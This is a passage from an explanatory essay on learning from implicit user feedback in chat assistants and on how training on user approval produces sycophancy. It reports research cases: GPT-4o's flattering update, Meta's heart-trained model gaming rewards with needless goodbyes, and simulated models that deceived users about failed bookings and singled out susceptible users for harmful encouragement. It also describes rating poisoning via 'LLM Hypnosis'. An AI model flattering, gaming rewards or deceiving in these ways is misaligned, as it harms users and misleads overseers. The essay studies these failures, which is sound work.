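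| Scrolling | The user is reading on | The user is hunting for the useful part | Scrolling down the results |

Researchers don't always agree on how to label a user's next message. In *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics*, Chugh, Mone and colleagues (2025) propose counting a follow-up as a sign that the user's goal was met and an attempt to fix the answer as a sign of failure. But Microsoft reports in *Learning from interaction with Microsoft Copilot (web)* that people often switch topics when they run into mistakes, so moving on can also be a sign of failure.

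Leaving a conversation is just as ambiguous. *TRACE* (2026) describes a detector of dissatisfaction in conversations with AI agents that gives an abrupt end to a session the same full weight as a thumbs-down. Search engineers made a similar assumption until they noticed good abandonment. The mistake does less harm here, where the detector only picks out sessions for further diagnosis, than it would if a company trained a model on the labels. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) also predicts that abandonment will be more common with generated answers, which makes implicit feedback harder to interpret.

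Feedback in chat also covers more than a click does, since a thumbs-down applies to a whole answer rather than to one document. *NExT-Search* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI search system splits a question into smaller queries, retrieves passages for each and then writes the answer. If someone dislikes the result, the log doesn't show which step went wrong.

### Silence and unread answers

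Click models estimate examination separately from relevance. This works well in search because a result's position is a good predictor of whether people look at it, and engineers can measure the effect of position by moving results around.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, adapted the idea to chat. They use it to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response and then guides the training of a language model. Their main example is copying:

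P(copy) = P(user likes the answer) × P(user acts on an answer they like)

This has the same form as the position-based model, except that the user's tendency to act replaces examination. That tendency depends on the task. People often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a casual conversation, even one they enjoyed.

Suppose people like 60% of factual answers and 90% of conversational ones. They copy half of the factual answers they like, 5% of the conversational answers they like, and none of the answers they dislike. They therefore copy 30% of all factual answers and 4.5% of all conversational ones. Among the answers they don't copy, they still like 43% of the factual ones and about 90% of the conversational ones. A reward model that treated every uncopied answer as disliked would strongly favour factual answers, which people like less.

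Wang and colleagues tested their method on copying simulated from three public datasets of ratings. On a safety dataset, their reward model explained 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 55% for a model that treated uncopied answers as disliked. On a dataset of helpfulness ratings, the figures were 31% and 12%. The advantage shrank when the simulated users copied most of the answers they liked. These gains are large, but the tests involved no real users, and the method assumes that a copy always means approval.

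People's tendency to act on an answer, such as by copying it, depends on both whether they read it and whether they had any use for a copy. A company might want to separate the two. Nearly everyone sees a chat answer because it fills much of the screen, but they may read only the first few lines. If someone stops after the first paragraph, neither their silence nor their thumbs-up is evidence about a mistake in the last one.

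### What mouse and gaze records add

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded how people read. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to talk to AI models on a special website. About ten times a second, the site recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

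The workers chose topics from lists of Wikipedia pages, asked at least three questions about each and spent at least 90 seconds on the conversation. They had to rate each answer before asking the next question. The researchers removed 24 workers after checking their gaze records and written summaries, which left 1,336 interactions from 59 people. In 695 of these, the worker saw answers from two models side by side and chose the better one, and in the other 641 the worker saw a single answer. The researchers called the dataset IFLLM, for "Implicit Feedback for Large Language Models".

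On average, people paid most attention to the early part of an answer, but individuals differed greatly. Some read steadily to the end, some reread, and some barely read the answer at all. Mouse position followed gaze closely on medium and long answers, because people had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll, but only weakly on short answers.

The researchers then tried to predict which of two answers a worker had preferred. A coin toss would be right half the time.

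| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | 55% |
| All mouse, gaze and length features | 61% |
| The 50 most useful of these features | 64% |
| The same 50 without gaze | 63% |
| The same 50 without the mouse | 61% |

The improvement from 55% to 64% is probably somewhat overstated, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 features using all the comparisons, including those they then used to test the predictions. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%.

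They also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers to 300 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after this training.

| Source of the preferences | Average gain in score |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.12 |
| Selected features without gaze | 0.35 |
| Selected features without the mouse | 0.11 |
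| All selected features | 0.19 |
| The workers' own choices | 0.11 |

Leaving gaze out produced the largest gain, 0.35. The most accurate predictor produced a gain of only 0.19, which isn't clearly different from the gain with text alone. Chang and colleagues suspect that noise in the webcam data spoiled the training. Oddly, the workers' own choices helped less than predictions of those choices, but the two training methods differed. The predictions came with confidence levels, so training could rely more on the clearest cases.

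In a small check, two people judged each of one model's answers to 30 questions. They found its answers better after training on all the selected features, but not after training on text alone. The check didn't include the version with the largest gain.

Ordinary users would probably give weaker signals. These workers had a reason to read both answers because they knew they would have to choose. Just 27 of them completed 80% of the tasks. Some of the most useful features compared time spent on the left answer with time on the right, which isn't possible in an ordinary chat with only one answer. The predictor also needs a record of someone reading each answer, so every new round of training would need new readers. The study is good evidence that mouse movements carry information about preferences, but it doesn't show how much they would reveal in everyday use.

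### Choosing between two answers

Joachims read clicks as comparisons because a comparison cancels out anything that affects both options equally, such as a poor list. The single-answer part of IFLLM supports this. Behaviour explained only about 5% of the variation in the workers' 1-to-5 ratings, partly because some people rate more generously than others, and individuals rarely changed their scores within a session. When the researchers instead asked whether the current answer was better than the previous one, behaviour predicted the reply 63% of the time.

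But these comparisons were also biased. Workers preferred the current answer in 70% of them, perhaps because it was fresher in their minds or because their later questions were better. The researchers had to discard some of these cases to balance the data.

Every page of search results lets the user choose among several results, so a search engine can collect comparisons without extra effort. A chat assistant gets them only when a user regenerates an answer or the service shows two at once. Regenerating is similar to skipping one result and clicking the next. If the user stops after the second answer, they may have preferred it.

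Someone who likes a chat assistant's first answer has no reason to ask for a second, so preferences inferred from such requests nearly all favour the later answer. Click > Skip Above had a similar defect, since a ranker could satisfy the preferences it produced by reversing the list. The defect does less harm in chat. If the same model wrote both answers, chance alone decided which came first, and a reward model that sees only the texts can't learn to reverse their order. It can still learn a false preference if the user stopped because they had given up.

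Side-by-side answers avoid this problem, and position seems to matter much less than in search. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Model A won 49.94% of the 137,293 votes with a clear winner. Compar:IA's visitors had no reason to expect either answer to be better, unlike the Cornell students, who strongly favoured Google's top result and had reason to trust its ranking.

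Any remaining position bias is easy to average out by randomizing where responses appear. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four models at once and placed the models on the screen at random. When they repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants, its position biases were stronger than people's, so simulated users are a poor way to estimate how strong the bias is in people.

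Presentation is harder to correct for. On Compar:IA, an answer's odds of winning were 11% higher for each standard deviation increase in bold type, 17% higher for vocabulary variety and 8% higher for length. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), people chose the longer of two answers in 60.2% of comparisons. AI judges chose it in 64.9%, so replacing people with them wouldn't remove the preference.

A search engine can move a page from first to fifth place without changing the page, but nobody can double the length of an answer without changing its content. The extra text may be padding, or it may be what the user needed, so a correction that removes the whole effect of length will also remove some real quality. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted Compar:IA's rankings for style and length, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. Comparisons with other benchmarks didn't show that the adjusted rankings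 measured ability better. Bold type is easier to study, because a service can show the same words with and without it.

### Answers that appear only once

Swapping the order of search results helps separate the effect of position from relevance, but it depends on many people typing the same query. Most chat prompts are unique and the assistant writes a new answer each time, so usually only one person sees a given answer.

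Suppose users copy 24% of an assistant's coding answers and 6% of its advice. At least two explanations fit these figures exactly.

| | Coding | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| First explanation: users like | 60% | 60% |
| … and copy this share of what they like | 40% | 10% |
| Second explanation: users like | 80% | 20% |
| … and copy this share of what they like | 30% | 30% |
| Copy rate in both cases | 24% | 6% |

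If the first explanation is correct, the assistant is equally good at both tasks, but if the second is, its advice is terrible. More conversations of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

Wang and colleagues' copying model has the same difficulty. One network predicts whether people like an answer and another predicts whether they act, and both take the whole prompt and answer as input. Swapping the two networks' predictions leaves the predicted copy rates unchanged. A two-tower model for search avoids this by giving position only to the bias tower. Wang and colleagues prove that their training method is unbiased if its estimates of who liked and who acted are correct, but copying data alone can't confirm those estimates. In their simulations, the tendency to act also depended on whether the user liked the answer, which may have made the two easier to learn than they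 would be from a real log.

Random assignment would restore part of what is missing. Suppose the company chooses at random between two versions of its assistant for each conversation.

| | Version A copied | Version B copied | B's approval relative to A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 24% | 18% | 0.75 times |
| Advice | 6% | 9% | 1.5 times |

As long as the version doesn't affect how readily a satisfied user copies an answer, that tendency cancels out when the versions are compared within each row. Version B is then worse at coding and better at advice under either explanation. By the usual formula for A/B tests, about 1,200 advice conversations per version would be enough to detect the difference in advice.

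The test still can't show whether people like the coding answers more than the advice. To find out, the company could ask a random sample of users, although some wouldn't reply. The assumption about copying can also fail. For example, if version B puts its advice in a box with a copy button, people may copy it more without liking it more.

The test also compares versions rather than individual answers. Each prompt contributes only one observation, so engineers have to combine similar prompts and assume that what holds for one holds for the others.

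Most assistants already choose their words partly at random, but this is unlikely to provide the necessary variation because a log will almost never contain the same long answer twice. If each word in a 200-word answer had a 90% chance of being chosen, the chance of getting exactly that answer would be about one in 1.4 billion.

Propensity weights are more practical when the assistant has only a few options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used them to estimate from old logs how a health-coaching assistant would perform if it always called a software tool or never did. The estimated combined score was 0.304 for always using the tool and 0.044 for never using it. But the 95% intervals ran from 0.001 to 0.524 and from −0.045 to 0.198, so even this simple choice couldn't be made with much confidence from the logs.

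### Long visits and long conversations

The 30-second rule counts a visit of more than 30 seconds to a search result as a success. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can fail when an AI summary appears above the results. If someone clicks a result below the summary and reads it for that long, the page was probably useful. But they may have clicked because the summary left out what they needed, or because it was good enough to make them curious.

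The researchers collected satisfaction ratings for 554 searches in a laboratory and 6,589 on a commercial search engine, where a pop-up asked people to rate the summary. On the commercial data, predictions from a simple dwell-time rule had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings, and predictions from a rule based on clicks and reworded queries had a correlation of 0.18. The researchers' own method has a language model interpret each action using the query, the summary and the page the user read, and then predict the rating. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.46. The added context improved the predictions, but they were still off by more than one point on average on a five-point scale.

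Long conversations are ambiguous in a similar way. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled the user's messages in conversations from two public logs. In the LMSYS log, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback on the previous answer, as did 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onward. Praise was rare, and many conversations are therefore long because the user keeps asking for changes.

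Feedback counted as negative doesn't always mean the user is unhappy. The study counts "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative, but someone might ask this while polishing a chart they already like. In the health-coaching study, average ratings fell only slightly, from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 from the fifteenth onward. Even that fall could be due to differences in who kept talking rather than worse answers.

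A company that tried to increase messages per conversation could see the number rise because its answers got worse, just as Bing's queries per user rose when a bug made its search results worse. Search engineers learned to compare a visit with what is normal for that kind of page. A chat company can similarly compare a conversation with what is normal for that kind of task, but it also has the messages, which often show why the conversation continued.

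### Complaints and corrections

Chat users often explain what was wrong with an answer, which a click can't show. Microsoft used what people wrote to its Copilot assistant to estimate how satisfied they were. A language model collected the ways users expressed satisfaction or frustration, summarised them as a scoring guide and applied it to new conversations. On conversations rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, this method scored 77.4 out of 100 on a standard measure of classification accuracy, while a reward model trained on other people's preferences scored 17.8. People who click a thumb may also be unusually outspoken in their messages, so the method might do worse on everyone else.

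Liu and colleagues sort verbal feedback into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting it, and asking for missing information. In full conversations, GPT-4o mini found only 36% of the feedback messages, and 61% of the messages it flagged were really feedback.

Praise was a poor guide to quality. In both logs, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers read through examples and found that users tended to praise the assistant when it answered requests it should have refused, and that some were encouraging it to go further. Training on praise could therefore teach a model to give harmful answers.

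The researchers then tested whether the content of complaints could improve a model. In up to 20,000 conversations from each log, they had GPT-4o mini replace an answer the user had complained about. For one set of replacements it was given only the user's request, and for the other it was also given the complaint. They trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users.

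| Log and model | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints raised the score in three of four tests on short questions but lowered it in all four tests on complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the requests less closely.

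A separate comparison on LMSYS supports this. A reward model scored the replacement that took the complaint into account higher 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it was given just the original request. An individual user's next want often differed from what the request called for.

*DRIFT* (2025) uses complaints more simply. It treats an answer that dissatisfied a real user as the rejected option and a new answer from the model being trained as the preferred one. It reports better results on WildBench than two other training methods. So knowing that an answer failed may be useful even when copying the user's suggestion isn't.

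Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to separate the suggestions that should change a model's general behaviour from those that shouldn't. Their method, SLIFT, splits each message into parts and compares each part with the original request:

- A "Fix" is something that any fully correct answer would need, such as a factual correction.
- A "Spec" is an optional refinement, such as an analogy about kitchens.
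- A "Null" gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, such as an unrelated request for a poem.

In feedback from real users, about 19% of the parts were Fixes, 43% were Specs and 38% were Nulls. SLIFT trains a small add-on that makes the model apply Fixes by default. A second add-on checks each new answer and either leaves it unchanged or suggests a refinement. The training doesn't use Nulls.

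With real feedback, SLIFT raised one model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from about 65.9% to 69.7%, and hardly changed its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Training the model to apply both Fixes and Specs by default gave an IFEval score of 67.6%. Learning when to ignore a possible refinement was essential, because leaving out examples of answers that needed no refinement lowered the score to 57.6%, well below the score before any training.

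The gains are modest, and real feedback is much messier than the simulated feedback researchers often use. An AI annotator found fully usable feedback in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users but only 50.4% of tasks with real users.

### The lessons side by side

| Lesson from search | Condition in search | Condition in chat | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence isn't rejection | Users may not have looked, and position helps to predict whether they did | Users may not have read the whole answer, or may have no reason to copy it | Holds, but position no longer measures attention |
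| Comparisons are more reliable than grades | Every results page offers a choice | Most users see one answer | Holds when there are two answers |
| Correct for position | Users trust the engine's order | Paired answers can appear in random order | Easy to deal with |
| Correct for presentation | A caption is separate from its page | Length and wording are part of the answer | Works for formatting, but only partly for length |
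| Move results to separate bias from quality | Many people see the same page in different places | Most answers appear once | Fails for single answers, but random assignment can compare versions |
| Judge time by the task | Similar pages show what is normal | A long conversation may be repair, polishing or interest | Holds, and the messages can help to explain the length |
| A second attempt can signal failure | The engine has to infer why the query changed | Users often say what was wrong | Holds, with richer evidence that may apply only to one user |

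## Training assistants on user approval

A search engine that learns from clicks can promote a bad page, but it can only reorder pages that other people wrote, whereas a chat assistant writes the answers its users judge. If training rewards the assistant for approval, it can learn to produce whatever people approve of, including flattery. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

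### How a flattering answer can win

Suppose people show an assistant business plans that all have a serious flaw. A correct answer points out the flaw, while a flattering one praises the plan. Only some users know enough about business to judge the answer. The approval rates in this table are made up.

| | Users who can judge the answer (30%) | Users who can't (70%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
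| Correct answer | 80% | 50% | 59% |
| Flattering answer | 20% | 90% | 69% |

The flattering answer gets ten points more approval, and it would stay ahead until 40% of users could judge it. Collecting more ratings wouldn't change this. Correcting for position or attention wouldn't either, because everyone in this example has read the answer.

Training can make a behaviour common even when the reward model favours it only slightly. In one common method, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model picks the one it predicts people will like best, and training makes answers like that more likely. Suppose 10% of the model's answers are flattering, and the reward model picks a flattering answer whenever there is at least one among four. Flattering answers will then be picked for 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of prompts. If the model learns to flatter at that rate, the next round raises it to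 81% and the one after that to 99.9%. Developers slow this down by penalising large departures from the original model and by rewarding other qualities. A search ranker with the same bias would at least leave the accurate pages in its index, where users could still find them.

People seem to prefer flattering answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. After eight turns, those with the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the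 same research, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. This gap is modest, but a reward model can learn to favor flattery from a small preference if it is consistent.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to roll out a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

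OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including changes to the model's memory and the freshness of its data. The update also added a reward signal, a score that training tries to raise, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

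Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In a made-up example, the main signal gives correct answers an advantage of 0.05 over flattering ones, and three changes each shift the balance by 0.02 towards flattery. Any one change leaves correct answers ahead, but all three together put flattering answers ahead by 0.01. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes a test with only the thumbs signal removed, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from users' ratings.

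OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and usage, so they partly measured the same signal that training had just increased. OpenAI could not use them to tell flattery from quality, just as Bing could not use its query count to tell a bug from an improvement.

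The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy itself. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the numbers, and it launched the update because users had responded well. It later described this as the wrong call.

### Meta's heart reactions

Meta has published more figures for a similar signal, the "Love" reaction, which is a heart that users of its Meta AI chatbot can give a reply by pressing on it. About 0.1% of messages receive one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts from a million examples, a tenth of which had received one.

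Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example. Hearts were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often gave one to end a chat warmly. Giving a heart, like copying, therefore depends on the occasion as well as the answer.

The researchers chose hearts partly because they were associated with return visits. New users whose heart ratio on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for the same difference in thumbs-up ratio. These are correlations, so people who already liked the chatbot may have both given more hearts and come back more.

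Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, changing only the weight on predicted hearts. For all three, they set the weight on helpfulness to 0.7 and on safety to 0.3, both scored by reward models trained on expert raters' judgements. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
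|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. Its 95% interval is about 19% to 37%, while the moderate version's is under 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues say in their summary that helpfulness and safety were maintained, but the scores they report for both fell.

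The farewells are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, presumably because satisfied people were ending their conversations, and the model learned to say goodbye. In some chats, the aggressive version said it repeatedly when the user's message was unclear. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The effect resembles clickbait, although no publisher was trying to cheat.

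The farewells can't explain much of the gain, because the share of replies containing "bye" rose by only about two percentage points. Even if these extra farewells earned hearts at twice the average rate, they would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the other 26 points probably came from a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks and good wishes. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It is harder to say whether this is gaming. Someone who wants company may be better off with a warmer reply, and raters who score helpfulness may undervalue that warmth. The live results measure how many hearts people gave, not whether they got the help they needed.

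### Models that single out susceptible users

Before either of these cases, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had used simulations to test what such training could lead to. They started with small models that already had safety training, mainly one with 8 billion parameters, and used other language models to play the users and rate the answers.

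In one setting, users of a therapy chatbot described a harmful urge and rated replies highly if they encouraged it. In another, an assistant's booking tool failed, and users rated the assistant poorly if it admitted this. Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot was encouraging the urges and the booking assistant was telling users that their bookings had succeeded.

These users rewarded bad behaviour by design, so the researchers also tried the therapy setting with mostly sensible users. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from details in the conversation. It gave them that encouragement and gave everyone else sound advice.

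Even a susceptible group of only 2% of users can change which policy earns the most approval. Suppose these users approve of sound advice 30% of the time and harmful advice 90% of the time, while other users approve of sound advice 70% of the time and harmful advice 20% of the time. Giving everyone sound advice earns 69.2% approval, and giving everyone harmful advice earns 21.4%. Giving harmful advice only to the susceptible users, and sound advice to the rest, earns the most, at 70.4%. Training that only maximises approval will favour this last policy if the model can tell the groups apart.

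The remedies Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Mixing in conventional safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the models' harmful behaviour but improved their scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the assistant from lying in the booking setting, but it then began to talk people out of booking, which is harder to detect. Scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests changed little after the original training, and not at all when only 2% of users were susceptible.

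The 2024 experiments involved no real users, so they show that this kind of training can produce targeting but not how often it does. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) later found a milder pattern in real ratings. It classified more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated, looking for those that could distort someone's beliefs or in which the person handed over value judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

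In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. The study also couldn't show how the same people would have rated a better answer. But it did find that ratings reflected only the harm users had noticed. Ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and well below average when they had acted on the assistant's advice or sent a message it had drafted, and often regretted it.

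People can also manipulate ratings, as they do clicks. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user's ratings could change the answers a model gave to everyone after being trained on them. The changed answers included false claims and insecure code. Honest ratings from other users diluted the effect less than one might expect, perhaps because most were about unrelated subjects. The effect was much weaker on most open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones. The experiments used small open models and couldn't test the safeguards of commercial systems.

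### The case for listening to users

Paid raters also like agreement, so replacing users' ratings with theirs might not avoid these problems. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of human preference data from Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Williams and colleagues also cite a study in which training on paid evaluators' feedback led models to mislead the evaluators about factual and coding questions.

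Sycophancy does not come only from ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure it after each stage of training in three families of open models. Training on preferences between answers increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models already had at least 92% of their later sycophancy score after the previous stage, in which they learned to imitate example answers. This is good evidence against preferences being the main cause in these models. It is weaker evidence about the GPT-4o update, because these models learned from prepared sets of preferences instead of live ratings from their own users.

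As in search, paid raters don't know what the user needed. Han and colleagues argue that raters who follow a company's guidelines may not represent ordinary users' priorities. OpenAI still considered thumbs ratings useful after withdrawing its update, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Ratings can also be useful for measuring a model that isn't trained to earn them. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, none trained directly to earn hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users later gave. Meta could therefore use the score to spot a version that people would like less before releasing it. The score is less reliable for a model trained to raise it, because the model may learn to give replies, such as needless farewells, that score well for the wrong reasons.

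### Search's defences applied to assistants

Search companies check what their engines learn from clicks against human ratings, long-run measures, guardrail metrics and tests on users whose clicks weren't used in training. In 2026, AI companies clearly use human judgement and pre-release tests, but there is less evidence that long-run measures have much influence on training.

Human raters have an advantage over users, even without more expertise, because a model can't tailor its flattery to them individually. As Williams and colleagues point out, the model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer. It can still learn what pleases raters on average. According to Sharma and colleagues, human feedback remains central to training assistants, although developers now often add examples generated from written principles.

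In one test, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers chose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference. Its choices neither raised nor lowered the rate of harmfully deferential replies by much, so it didn't share the strong bias of the raw ratings.

Long-run measures work worse for assistants than for search. Bing could use sessions per user because people whose searches fail eventually notice and go elsewhere. But if an assistant wrongly tells someone they were right in a quarrel, they may never find out. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic model, though they said this after a single conversation and the intention may not last. A company that rewarded return visits could still end up rewarding flattery.

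Asking people to rate advice again after they have acted on it would be better than relying only on their first rating, at least where the results are visible. In April 2025, OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In 2026, Sharma and colleagues still listed training on long-term outcomes as an idea worth investigating.

A guardrail metric can block a popular but harmful change only if it measures that harm. In May 2025 OpenAI promised to include sycophancy tests in its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour stop a release even when A/B tests looked good. That commitment would have covered the GPT-4o update, but it doesn't show how OpenAI has decided later launches. In October 2026 the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported, in *Egy korszak véget ér*, that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to disagree with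 users when it had good reason to. Sharma and colleagues describe structured tests before release as existing practice at several leading developers.

Guardrails can also apply during training. Meta's method used a separate set of prompts for each reward model, so replies to the prompts scored for hearts were not also scored for helpfulness, and a needless goodbye there drew no helpfulness penalty. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. They expect this to allow a farewell when the conversation is over and discourage it otherwise.

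A sycophancy test that penalises a model whenever it changes its answer after an objection will also penalise it for accepting a valid correction. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model can become less reliable if developers suppress users' influence without preserving the model's ability to learn from what users tell it. One test in Yang and colleagues' study addresses this by counting cases where the model abandons a correct answer separately from those where it corrects a wrong one.

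Developers routinely test models on new users, as OpenAI and Meta both did in the cases above. This shows whether a model has learned what pleases people in general or only the quirks of the users whose ratings it was trained on. However, new users enjoy flattery as much as the earlier ones did, so a test that measures only their approval will also reward flattery.

Average results would not reveal a model that treats a few people differently. If 2% of users were susceptible, only about 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations would come from them. Williams and colleagues showed the difference by giving the same model two conversations that differed only in how they described the user's character. A company could run the same check on a new model before any real user talks to it.
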